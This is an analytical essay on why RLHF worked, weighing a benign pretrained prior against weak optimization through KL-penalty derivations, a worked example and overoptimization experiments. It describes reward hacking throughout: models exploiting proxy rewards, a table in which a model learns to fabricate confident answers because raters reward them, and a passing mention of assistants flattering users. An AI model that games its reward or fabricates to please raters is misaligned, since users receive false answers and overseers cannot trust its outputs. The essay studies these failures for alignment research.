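# Pretrained prior or weak optimization: telling apart two explanations of why RLHF worked

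## RLHF, the KL penalty and two explanations of why it worked

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It was used to train ChatGPT and most of the assistants that followed, and it worked better than much early writing on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want) had predicted. That writing focused on a failure seen in older reinforcement learning, in which a program trained to score well finds a way of scoring that nobody intended. For example, one program that played Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. RLHF also trains on an imperfect score, but the assistants it produced were mostly helpful and inoffensive.

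There are two main explanations of why RLHF worked. The prior-anchoring explanation is that a model that has learned to imitate human text already behaves in mostly benign ways, and training stayed near that starting point. The weak-optimization explanation is that developers did not push the model towards the score hard enough for the score's errors to dominate. The two are easy to confuse because in ordinary RLHF the KL penalty, which penalizes departure from a fixed model, both keeps training near its starting point and limits how hard it optimizes.

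### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of any opening text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, or with four more questions, as in an exam paper. It also reproduces the insults, prejudices and falsehoods in the text it learned from. The pretrained prior is the base model's probability distribution over behaviours.

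RLHF then usually takes three steps. First, people write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the base model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). Next, people pick the better of two answers, many times over, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a single score. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In the early systems, these steps used far less compute and data than pretraining. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, pretraining accounted for 98 percent of both.

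The reward model's score is a proxy reward, an imperfect measure that training optimizes. What people want is harder to measure, so researchers use a second, more trustworthy score, the gold reward, to represent it. Early in training, the two rewards tend to rise together. With further training, the proxy reward may keep rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimization. Some forms of it are obvious, such as the repeated text, language switches and strings of special characters listed in a textbook chapter published by Manning. Others are harder to notice, such as mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

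### Why developers added a KL penalty

During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. Training then maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model)

where KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and the KL coefficient β sets the price of each nat. To compute the divergence, one takes answers from the trained model and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for them. Suppose the trained model gives some answer ten times the probability that the reference model gave it. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty takes 0.23 off that answer's reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

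The immediate reason for the penalty was practical. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that plain reward maximization has a degenerate solution in which the model puts all probability on the single highest-scoring text. Khalifa and colleagues had illustrated the problem in 2021 with a reward of 1 for any text containing "Paris" and 0 for the rest. The model ended up mentioning Paris as often as it could, although one mention earned the full reward. The penalty preserves the original model's variety and fluency. It also keeps answers within the range where the reward model is reliable, since that model learned from comparisons of fairly ordinary answers.

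The reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, according to the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A model can therefore be close to its reference and still be some way from its pretrained prior.

### The case for the pretrained prior

Korbak and colleagues gave the formal account that best fits the prior-anchoring explanation. They showed that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution, weighs each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, and arrives at a posterior. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the ideal trained model is the posterior, which gives each text its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. On this view, training reweights behaviours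 the model already had, so a text that the reference model would almost never produce stays rare unless its reward is very large.

They concluded that the divergence term must account for the success, because reinforcement learning degenerates without it, while methods that minimize a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. The argument holds for fluency and variety but doesn't extend to good behaviour, because Bayes' rule preserves a prior whether it favours good behaviour or bad. They also concede that a reward model is only a proxy, and that a language model can learn to exploit its errors. Even the point about variety needs a qualification, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) supplied in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Their revised version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to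 Mode Collapse*, identifies common conditions, such as a low KL coefficient and equal rewards for correct answers, in which the target distribution itself lacks variety.

The missing premise, that the prior is benign, appeared in a forum discussion of the Bayesian paper. A critic had called staying close to the original distribution something of a hack, and preferred to capture what people care about more accurately and then optimize that. Korbak suggested that web text might already be approximately aligned with human preferences and need only a slight adjustment. Learning the adjustment would be easier than learning good behaviour from scratch, since the reward model would have to be right only about texts that resemble web text. Korbak offered no measurement to support this. The suggestion also relies on the rival explanation, because a reward model that is right only near web text is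 safe only while training stays there.

By 2026, developers were spending heavily on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, say, a coding problem. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designs modelled on the brain, made the broader argument that year that language models still got far more of their abilities from imitating human text. Even if reinforcement learning of this kind took half of all compute, it might contribute only 0.01 percent of the information a model absorbs, because a long attempt at a problem yields little more than a pass or a fail. The models' written reasoning also remained mostly legible, although rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep it that way. Byrnes argued that a model built by imitation inherits the human range of conduct, including its faults, whereas capabilities built by reinforcement learning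 tend to come with a ruthless pursuit of the score.

One reader objected that the count of information is weak evidence about alignment, because most of what a model absorbs is facts about the world and a change to its goals might take very few bits. The objection is strong, and Byrnes accepted much of it. Byrnes also does not wholly side with either explanation. In a 2025 essay, Byrnes had argued that RLHF depends on mild optimization, and that strong optimization against the same reward model would find worthless answers that score highly.

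### The case for weak optimization

The mechanism behind the weak-optimization explanation appears most clearly in an argument against RLHF. In December 2022, in the comments on Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, the researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, set it out in four steps:

1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. Raters prefer an impressive fabrication to "I don't know".
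2. A model trained to predict text keeps some of the correlations found in text between what raters notice (an answer looks well reasoned) and what they want (it is coherent and agrees with other sources).
3. Reinforcement learning breaks these correlations, because it rewards only what raters notice.
4. Filtering, which means generating many answers and keeping those that raters like, preserves the correlations while it selects.

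The same argument in reverse explains why RLHF worked. The correlations survived because training was too light to break them. The pretrained model is also part of this explanation because, according to the second step, the correlations came from it.

Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a small model of the third step. In it, a language model mixes three components in fixed proportions. One produces claims that are true and persuasive, another true claims with no effect on persuasiveness, and the third persuasive claims with no regard for truth. Selecting the most persuasive outputs raises their average truthfulness, because the true-and-persuasive component contributed to many of them. But reinforcement learning can change the proportions. If the component that ignores truth is the most persuasive on average, training gives it all the weight, and average truthfulness drops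 to zero. Marks doubted that the example captures real RLHF, because it makes filtering look harmless, while strong enough filtering is known to overoptimize too.

Buck replied to davidad that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ends in a reweighted version of the original distribution, so there is no general reason to expect it to cause worse distortion than filtering. Davidad had not realized that developers measured the penalty from a fixed model throughout training, and afterwards felt "slightly better about RLHF now, but not much". Erik Jenner thought the main question was how much selection pressure one applies, whatever the method. This is the most general form of the weak-optimization explanation, which does not depend on any special defect of reinforcement learning.

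In the same thread, a commenter posting as LawrenceC connected the penalty to an older proposal, the quantilizer. A quantilizer draws at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the actions that some trusted distribution would produce, rather than taking the highest-scoring action. If that distribution leads to disaster once in 10,000 draws, the quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000, however wrong the score is. Another forum commenter observed that AI developers had arrived at much the same thing by accident. They added the KL penalty because outputs degenerated without it, and got bounded optimization from a roughly safe starting point. The commenter warned that the benefit may not last, since developers who run several stages of training, and measure each stage's penalty from the model before it, can move far from the original model in small steps.

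A KL penalty loosely resembles a quantilizer. LawrenceC imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards between 0 and 100, and one freak sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. A quantilizer that draws from the top hundredth picks the freak sentence about once in 10,000 tries. Under a KL penalty, the freak sentence dominates the output unless β exceeds roughly 7,000, and at that setting the best ordinary sentence is only about 1 percent more likely than the worst. So the penalty protects well against modest errors in the reward but poorly against enormous ones. The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the product of the risk in the trusted distribution and the strength of the selection. RLHF could have worked because that risk was small (prior anchoring) or because the selection was weak (weak optimization), and a good outcome alone cannot show which.

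### Perhaps the feedback was good enough

Both explanations rest on the assumption that the reward had faults which something else kept in check. Alternatively, the feedback may simply have been adequate for the tasks people set. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known RLHF projects in which pairs of annotators agreed only 68 and 72 percent of the time. But this disagreement is partly noise, which averages out over many thousands of comparisons. The damaging errors are the ones raters share, such as davidad's example of raters who favour a confident fabrication, and agreement rates cannot reveal those.

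The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, comes closest to defending this view in its 2025 essay *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The essay describes pretraining as "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and holds post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, mostly responsible for both good and bad behavior. Anthropic's model Claude behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained, and hardly at all like the robots of science fiction. It shares Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most people who write on the internet do not have. The essay argues that Claude's flattery of users also comes from what post-training rewarded.

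These observations show that post-training selects the character a model presents, but not that it could have built that character from any starting point. One reader of the essay suggested that post-training makes a model flatter people, and pretraining supplies the rest of what flatterers do. The essay also predicts that the influence of post-training will grow with its share of compute, but acknowledges that it has no formal argument for the link. Byrnes's estimate points to the opposite conclusion because it counts information instead of compute, though neither quantity measures values.

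### Where the explanations part

Suppose developers keep pretraining as it is and do much more reinforcement learning. If RLHF worked because optimization was weak, behaviour should get worse as the model learns to exploit the reward's errors, however benign the base model. If it worked because of the pretrained prior, behaviour should hold as long as the model stays near that prior, even under long training. If it worked because the feedback was good, behaviour should depend on whether the reward stays accurate on harder tasks. Developers have already moved towards more reinforcement learning. According to a lecture that accompanies the RLHF Book, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, makers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty so that the models would learn more. Restraints have since begun to return with large-scale tool use, but they limit drift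 from the distribution that produced the training samples rather than from a fixed reference.

Suppose post-training stayed the same but the pretraining text changed. If the prior-anchoring explanation is right, the finished assistant should change too. If weak optimization or good feedback is the main reason RLHF worked, the same post-training should produce much the same assistant from any reasonable body of text. Alex Turner, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, takes the first possibility seriously. He worries about stories of rebellious machines in the training data and wants experiments that scatter such text through pretraining. The AI Futures Project expects one more story to make almost no difference, but thinks developers should filter the data if experiments show otherwise.

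## Why changing the KL coefficient cannot tell the explanations apart

Repeating the same reinforcement learning at several values of the KL coefficient β cannot tell the two explanations apart, because both predict that behaviour will get worse as β falls. The pretrained-prior explanation is that the model has left its benign prior, and the weak-optimization explanation is that it has optimized a faulty reward too hard. Varying β is still the obvious test to try, since it only requires changing one number, whereas pretraining a second model on different text is expensive.

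Published descriptions of the KL coefficient β show how close the two explanations are. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes β as the strength of an anchor. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the KL penalty as a reliable mechanism for controlling optimization. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), combines both descriptions in one sentence, saying that a large β penalizes drift strongly and a small one permits "more aggressive reward optimization". All three are right, as a little algebra shows.

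### The optimum of the penalized objective

Take a single prompt, and suppose that training could set the probability π(y) of each answer y freely, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is then

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where r(y) is the proxy reward and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the answer. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so a little extra probability must be worth the same wherever it goes. Differentiating with respect to π(y) gives that worth as r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β. Setting this equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

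π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes, and β plays the part of temperature. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward instead. That gave them DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

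For any two answers A and B, Z cancels:

log-odds of A over B after training = log-odds of A over B in the reference model + [r(A) − r(B)]/β

The first term on the right comes from the prior. The second comes from the reward, and β sets its size. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the reward, the reference model, the type of penalty and the penalty's strength together determine the optimum. A sweep over β varies only the penalty's strength.

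### Reward and distance rise together

It is easier to follow a sweep in terms of η = 1/β, which grows as the penalty weakens. When η increases slightly, each answer's probability changes in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the current average. Two results follow, which Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BRAT*, prove in integral form:

- expected proxy reward rises at the rate Var(r), the variance of the reward among the model's current answers;
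- KL divergence from the reference model rises at the rate η · Var(r).

Neither rate can be negative, so lowering β never reduces the reward or the divergence, and whenever one rises the other does too. Dividing the first rate by the second gives β, which is the reward gained per nat of divergence at the margin. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) adds that no other model gets more reward at the same divergence, so a sweep traces the best available trade-off between them. The sweep starts at the reference model when η is zero and approaches pure reward maximization as η grows.

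Near the start of the curve, the reward gained is about η · Var(r) and the divergence is about half of η² · Var(r), so reward grows with the square root of divergence. Bai and colleagues observed a similar pattern throughout RLHF training, and Korbak and colleagues listed it among the things their Bayesian account did not yet explain. The approximation only partly explains this pattern, because it soon becomes inaccurate as η increases. Zhou and colleagues found it substantially off on answers from real models once η reached 2.

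The damage that errors in the reward can do also depends on η. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is about robot control, but one of its lemmas covers any model of this form. Suppose the proxy reward is never wrong by more than ε. Training on the proxy and training on the true reward would then produce models whose probabilities for any set of answers differ by at most ½(exp(2ηε) − 1). With ε at 0.1, that limit is 0.11 at η = 1 and 0.61 at η = 4. This is the weak-optimization explanation in mathematical form, and the η in the exponent also sets the distance from the prior. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) makes this connection explicitly, stating that reducing the tilt towards the reward reduces both the distance from the base distribution and the rate at which probability moves to bad outcomes.

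### An example with two answers

Suppose a user asks a question that the model cannot answer. If the model admits this, it gets a proxy reward of 0. If it confidently makes something up, it gets 2, because raters like confident answers. The base model, which is also the reference model here, makes something up 1 percent of the time. The log-odds of this exploitative answer start at log(1/99), or about −4.6, and training adds 2/β.

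| β | Log-odds of exploitation | Exploitative answers | Mean proxy reward | KL from the base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | −4.6 | 1% | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.6 | 7% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 36% | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 3.4 | 97% | 1.94 | 4.32 |

A supporter of prior anchoring can point to the last column, where the model at β = 1 has barely moved from a base that was honest 99 percent of the time, and becomes dishonest only as it moves away. A supporter of weak optimization can point to the column before it, because fabrication takes over as the model collects more of a reward that was wrong from the start. Both explanations fit the same four rows, and a finer sweep would not help, because any extra row would lie on the same curve.

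The honest answer remains the more likely one until β falls to about 0.44, where the two terms cancel. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives the general result that the optimum still favours an answer the reward ranks lower if the reference model favours that answer strongly enough. The paper addresses cases where the reward is right and the reference model keeps the optimum from following it. Here the reward is wrong, so the same effect protects the user.

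The formula also quantifies a worry from the forum discussion of quantilizers, that developers who measure each stage's penalty from the previous stage's model can move far from the original model in steps that each look small. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so n stages at the same β have the same optimum as one stage at β/n. Two stages at β = 1 would raise fabrication to 36 percent, and four would raise it to 97 percent.

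### What a sweep leaves out

The experiment that would separate the explanations varies two factors, the prior and the strength of optimization. Each can be favourable or unfavourable, which gives four combinations.

| | Weak optimization (large β) | Strong optimization (small β) |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign prior** | Both explanations predict good behaviour | Both predict worse behaviour |
| **Harmful prior** | Prior anchoring predicts bad behaviour; weak optimization predicts mostly good behaviour | Both predict bad behaviour |

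Sweeping the KL coefficient on an ordinary model fills only the top row, where both explanations predict the same results. The bottom-left cell matters most, because there a model with a worse prior gets the same light training. If that model behaves nearly as well as the ordinary one, the benign prior contributed little to the ordinary model's good behavior. If it behaves badly, light training was not enough by itself. The right-hand column is also useful, but only for comparing the rows. If strong optimization makes both models equally bad, it has wiped out the difference between their priors. If a gap remains, the prior still matters under strong optimization.

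Varying the KL coefficient on the harmful model alone would not separate the explanations either, since it would fill only the bottom row. Researchers need to fill both rows, using models that differ in conduct but not in ability, and to match the strength of optimization across the two rows. Matching is difficult because optimization is usually measured by distance from the reference model, and each row has a different reference model.

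Varying other settings on a single model also stays within that model's row. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes, but sweeping that target is essentially the same as sweeping β. Stopping training earlier or later has much the same effect. Even setting β to zero, the last point of a sweep, removes the penalty but not the prior. In the formula, the reference model then matters only for breaking ties, but real training still has to start from some model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical analysis of training on reasoning problems, finds that without a KL penalty a model collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most probable at the start.

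*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* offers a partial exception. It adds a second parameter, α, as an exponent on the reference model's probabilities, which multiplies the first term in the log-odds by α. In the example, setting α to 0.5 would change the prior's term from −4.6 to −2.3 and leave the reward's term alone. This separates the two terms, but it only changes how much the prior's preferences count, and a harmful prior has different preferences. Lowering α also weakens the model's preference for coherent text along with its preference for honesty.

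### Could one simply sample the base model?

A good objection is that, in the example, we can find out what the prior contributed without a second model. Sampling the base model shows that it fabricates 1 percent of the time, and the formula gives the result for any other starting rate. The sweep contains the same information, because a plot of the log-odds against 1/β is a straight line whose intercept is the prior log-odds and whose slope is the difference in reward.

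Researchers do use the formula in this way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 answers to each prompt from the reference model and weights each by the exponential of its scaled proxy reward. It then estimates the gold reward and the divergence from the weighted pool, without any training. This works well for common behaviours but is harder for rare ones. If the reference model fabricates once in 100,000 answers, a pool of 8,192 has about an 8 percent chance of containing a fabrication, yet at β = 0.125 the true optimum would fabricate 99 percent of the time.

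A larger pool would fix that. The more serious problem is that the formula describes the optimum, and real training usually stops somewhere else. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures the shortfall exactly, as β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the optimum. It also gives a test for whether training has reached the optimum, based on the condition from which the formula is derived: the reward minus β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] must be the same for every answer to a prompt.

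Several experiments suggest that ordinary training ends well short of this condition. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics, where runs with a larger β reached the same reward at a lower divergence. If every run had been on the ideal curve, runs with the same reward would have had the same divergence. The sweep still cannot tell the explanations apart, because every run starts from the same model, and these departures from the curve also make its intercept and slope unreliable measures of the prior and the reward.

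*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Models were trained to summarize Reddit posts, and the reference model was replaced with the current model at regular intervals. In theory this is the staged training described above, so some lower, fixed β should do equally well. No fixed β did for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The gold reward model preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 78 percent of the time with resets and 62 percent with a fixed reference. Resets also helped two of the other three models, but not the largest Qwen model. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to long training between resets, which they say settles in regions where the reward model is more accurate. Whatever the reason, two procedures with the same optimum produced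 different models, so knowing the optimum was not enough to predict the outcome.

The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on some answers also changes others that nobody scored. Zhou and colleagues computed an update from 16 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems, then measured how closely its effect on 48 other answers to the same problems matched the direction the formula calls for. The match was about nine times worse than on the original 16 in all three base models they tried. It was still well above chance, so part of the update was general, but most of it was specific to the sample. These were single updates on problems with right and wrong answers, and human feedback may behave differently. Still, if the formula predicts so little about new answers to old prompts, it cannot be trusted to predict behavior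 on new prompts, which is what matters in a widely used assistant. Researchers therefore have to train from a different prior to find out what effect it has.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a long study of how to use language models safely as predictors, raised a similar doubt. It presented the Bayesian result as desirable, because a model that only updates its prior would be easier to reason about, but questioned whether the result holds in practice, since explicit KL penalties seemed to add little to early stopping.

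### Could both explanations be right?

A deeper objection is that the two explanations are compatible. Weak optimization leaves a model near its starting point, which is good only if the starting point is good. A benign prior no longer protects the model once optimization is strong enough to overcome it. The two terms add together in the log-odds formula, so it makes little sense to ask which one kept fabrication at 7 percent. On this view, the bottom-left cell of the grid cannot distinguish the explanations, because a sensible supporter of weak optimization would also expect a bad starting point to produce a bad result.

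The objection is correct about any single training run. It rules out the extreme version of each explanation, in which one factor would have been enough regardless of the other. But it leaves open how much each factor varies in practice and how much difference that variation makes, so the two sides can still disagree about whether a realistic change to the pretraining text would noticeably change the finished assistant. The answer depends on the distance between the two rows, which can be measured.

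There is also disagreement about whether differences between base models last as optimization grows. Under the formula, two base models' log-odds of exploiting the reward differ by the same amount at every β, even when both exploit it so often that the difference is hard to see. Real training might shrink this gap, if reinforcement learning overwrites what the model learned in pretraining, or widen it, if early differences decide which strategies get rewarded and reinforced. We can't tell which from the formula or from a sweep of β on one model. The answer affects where safety effort should go. If the gap lasts, filtering or adding to the pretraining text is worthwhile even for heavily trained models. If it closes, that effort is better spent on more accurate rewards and on limits to training.

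### What a sweep can show

Sweeping the KL coefficient is a valid way to find where overoptimization begins for one model and one reward. In the idealized setting, the gold reward changes with η at a rate equal to the covariance between gold and proxy reward among the model's current answers. The gold reward rises as long as answers with higher proxy reward also tend to have higher gold reward, and starts to fall when that relationship reverses. In the fabrication example, the covariance is negative from the start because the only way to gain proxy reward is to make things up. In a realistic task, many answers score higher on both rewards, so the gold reward rises first. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) works out how the gold reward changes from start to finish for a small set of answers, and attributes the eventual fall to the mismatch between the two rewards.

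The divergence at which gold reward stops rising depends on both the reward and the training method. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared several penalty coefficients and found that gold reward rose consistently only while the model stayed close to its starting point. A different method, which kept the model to the kinds of answers the reward model had learned from, let it move further from that point without overoptimizing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence. But they warned against using divergence to compare different methods, since reinforcement learning diverges far more than best-of-n sampling (drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest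 proxy reward) for the same improvement. They also pointed out that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

Sweeps can also compare two algorithms. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the coefficient for a new algorithm and for PPO, the standard one, and plotted reward against divergence for both. The two curves were nearly the same on summarization and on dialogue. The comparison is fair because both algorithms had the same starting model and reward, so it cannot show what a different starting model would have done.

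## Experiments that vary only the KL penalty, down to zero

Most later work on overoptimization copies an experiment by Gao and colleagues. Collecting human judgements throughout every training run would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, the gold reward model. It picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those choices. They then took versions of GPT-3 that had already learned to imitate human-written answers, optimized them against the proxies, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

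This design makes overoptimization easy to measure, but it leaves out the errors that human raters make, because a proxy counts as wrong only where it disagrees with the gold model. If raters like confident fabrications, a gold model trained on their choices will probably score them highly too, and fabrication will count as a success.

### How gold reward changes with distance

As training moved a model away from its starting point, gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the curves that fitted best were:

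- best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, a sets how fast gold reward initially rises, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that rise. They chose the form of the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers (a KL of about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats).

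For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1), which is a divergence of about 7 nats if a is twice b and about 55 nats if a is three times b. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b and roughly the same a, so their peaks came later. The language model in these runs always had 1.2 billion parameters and the same starting point, so a given distance from the same prior could be safe with one reward model and harmful with another.

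### A penalty that worked like early stopping

These reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues added one only in a separate sweep, where the language model and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. A larger penalty made a run level off sooner, but penalized and unpenalized runs had the same gold reward at any given KL divergence. The penalty's effect on gold reward was therefore "akin to early stopping".

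When a reader asked online whether the researchers had quantified this, they replied that the curves overlapped, so early stopping alone could reach any point on the frontier between gold reward and divergence. They had no data at hand on whether a penalized model and an early-stopped one at the same divergence were similar. Two models can be equally far from their starting point and equally good on average but still have changed in different ways.

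The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as theory predicts. But it produced no measurable gain in gold reward, so it only widened the gap between the two scores.

Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training algorithm's settings (hyperparameters), which they had mostly left at their defaults. In the online exchange, they said they were less confident in this result than in the paper's others. It also comes from one size of language model and one size of proxy.

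If the result holds, it fits both explanations, whether a penalty or early stopping limited the runs. Within a run, divergence grew almost steadily with the number of training steps, so the less optimized models were also closer to the model they started from. But the result counts against Korbak and colleagues' argument that RLHF owes its success to the KL penalty, because early stopping worked equally well.

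### Why a larger model is not a different prior

Gao and colleagues also changed the initial model, which looks more like a test of the prior. Their 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter models reached their peak gold reward at nearly the same divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger model started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. Results were similar with proxy reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

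However, both models belonged to the GPT-3 series and had learned from the same human-written answers, and the larger one was better at imitating much the same text. Gao and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result, because if RLHF works like Bayesian inference, a larger model may only be a more accurate version of the same prior. A test of the prior needs models that differ in conduct but not in ability, and these two differed more in ability than in conduct. The comparison suggests that a more able model does not exploit a reward model sooner, at least between these two sizes, although distances measured from different starting models are not strictly comparable.

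### Moving further without overoptimizing

If RLHF worked because the model stayed close to the initial model, moving further away should do harm in any direction. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* provides evidence against this, since its method let a model move further without overoptimizing than KL-penalized models could.

The method gives the proxy reward model a second output, trained to predict the next token in the reward model's training answers. If this output gives a token less than a 1 in 10,000 chance, the token counts as unsupported, and training assigns a very low value to any answer that continues from it. Supported answers keep their ordinary scores. The initial model was Alpaca-7B, the gold reward model had 8 billion parameters, and the three proxies had between 774 million and 2.7 billion.

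To check whether the distinction mattered, the researchers collected answers from ordinary reinforcement learning runs and measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model about which of two answers was better. It agreed 72 to 76 percent of the time on supported answers across three runs, but only 58 to 62 percent of the time on unsupported ones, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Unsupported tokens also became much more common as ordinary training began to overoptimize, but stayed rare under the new method.

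A KL penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, regardless of whether the reward model can score the new text accurately. Distance therefore seems to have worked as a rough substitute for whether the reward could still be trusted. An untested calculation by Gao and colleagues is consistent with this. Their fitted curve implies that collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model k times along the way would increase gold reward by b·d·log k at the same total distance.

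This result weakens the simplest form of both explanations. The model did well even though it moved further from its initial model, and its proxy reward kept rising, so by that measure optimization was not weak. The result best fits the view that feedback works where it is accurate. A looser form of the prior-anchoring explanation is still possible, because the supported answers were fairly ordinary text and the method kept the model close to them instead of to its starting point.

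Most of these experiments again used a reward model as the judge. In a smaller test with GPT-4o as the judge, ordinary PPO beat the initial model 51 percent of the time after 79 steps and 47 percent after 158, while the new method's win rate rose from 58 to 62 percent. Because the published algorithm keeps a KL penalty alongside the new restriction, the results show that a better restriction lets the model move further from the initial model, but they don't show that it needs no restriction at all.

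### What remains when β is zero

Without the penalty, three things still tie the trained model to the pretrained one.

Most basically, training starts from the pretrained weights, so reinforcement learning adjusts a network that already has language, knowledge and a range of behavior. The reward doesn't have to preserve these, because whatever training doesn't change stays as it was.

PPO also limits each step. It compares each token's probability with its probability under a recent version of the model, and typically stops rewarding an increase beyond 20 percent. Gao and colleagues describe this as an implicit KL penalty, and observed that it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit one, though they did not know why. But the limit does not cap the total change over many steps. At 20 percent a step, a token could become a million times more probable in 76 steps. In Gao and colleagues'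 runs without an explicit penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Finally, reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces. The RLHF Book lecture on regularization shows a run of about a million episodes with β at zero, starting directly from a base model. If the model gave some answer a one-in-a-billion chance throughout such a run, that answer would have about a 0.1 percent chance of ever appearing, however high its reward. The probabilities do change during training, so a model may still reach a strange answer through a series of less strange ones, provided that each of them earns more reward than the last. (DPO has a coefficient also called β, but it learns from a fixed set of answers, so this tie doesn't apply to it in the same way.)

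### How far training moves without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how strong these ties are. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained one set of models with supervised fine-tuning and another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only success and used no KL penalty.

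Both methods could reach similar performance on the new task, but fine-tuning weakened older abilities, as measured by tests of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding. Reinforcement learning left those abilities almost unchanged. In a small image-classification network that could be trained to convergence, divergence from the initial model on the new task explained nearly all of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The relationship was weaker in the language models (R² = 0.71).

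Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to the source of the training answers. A simpler algorithm that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that learned from other models' good and bad answers behaved like fine-tuning. They also proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-passing solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

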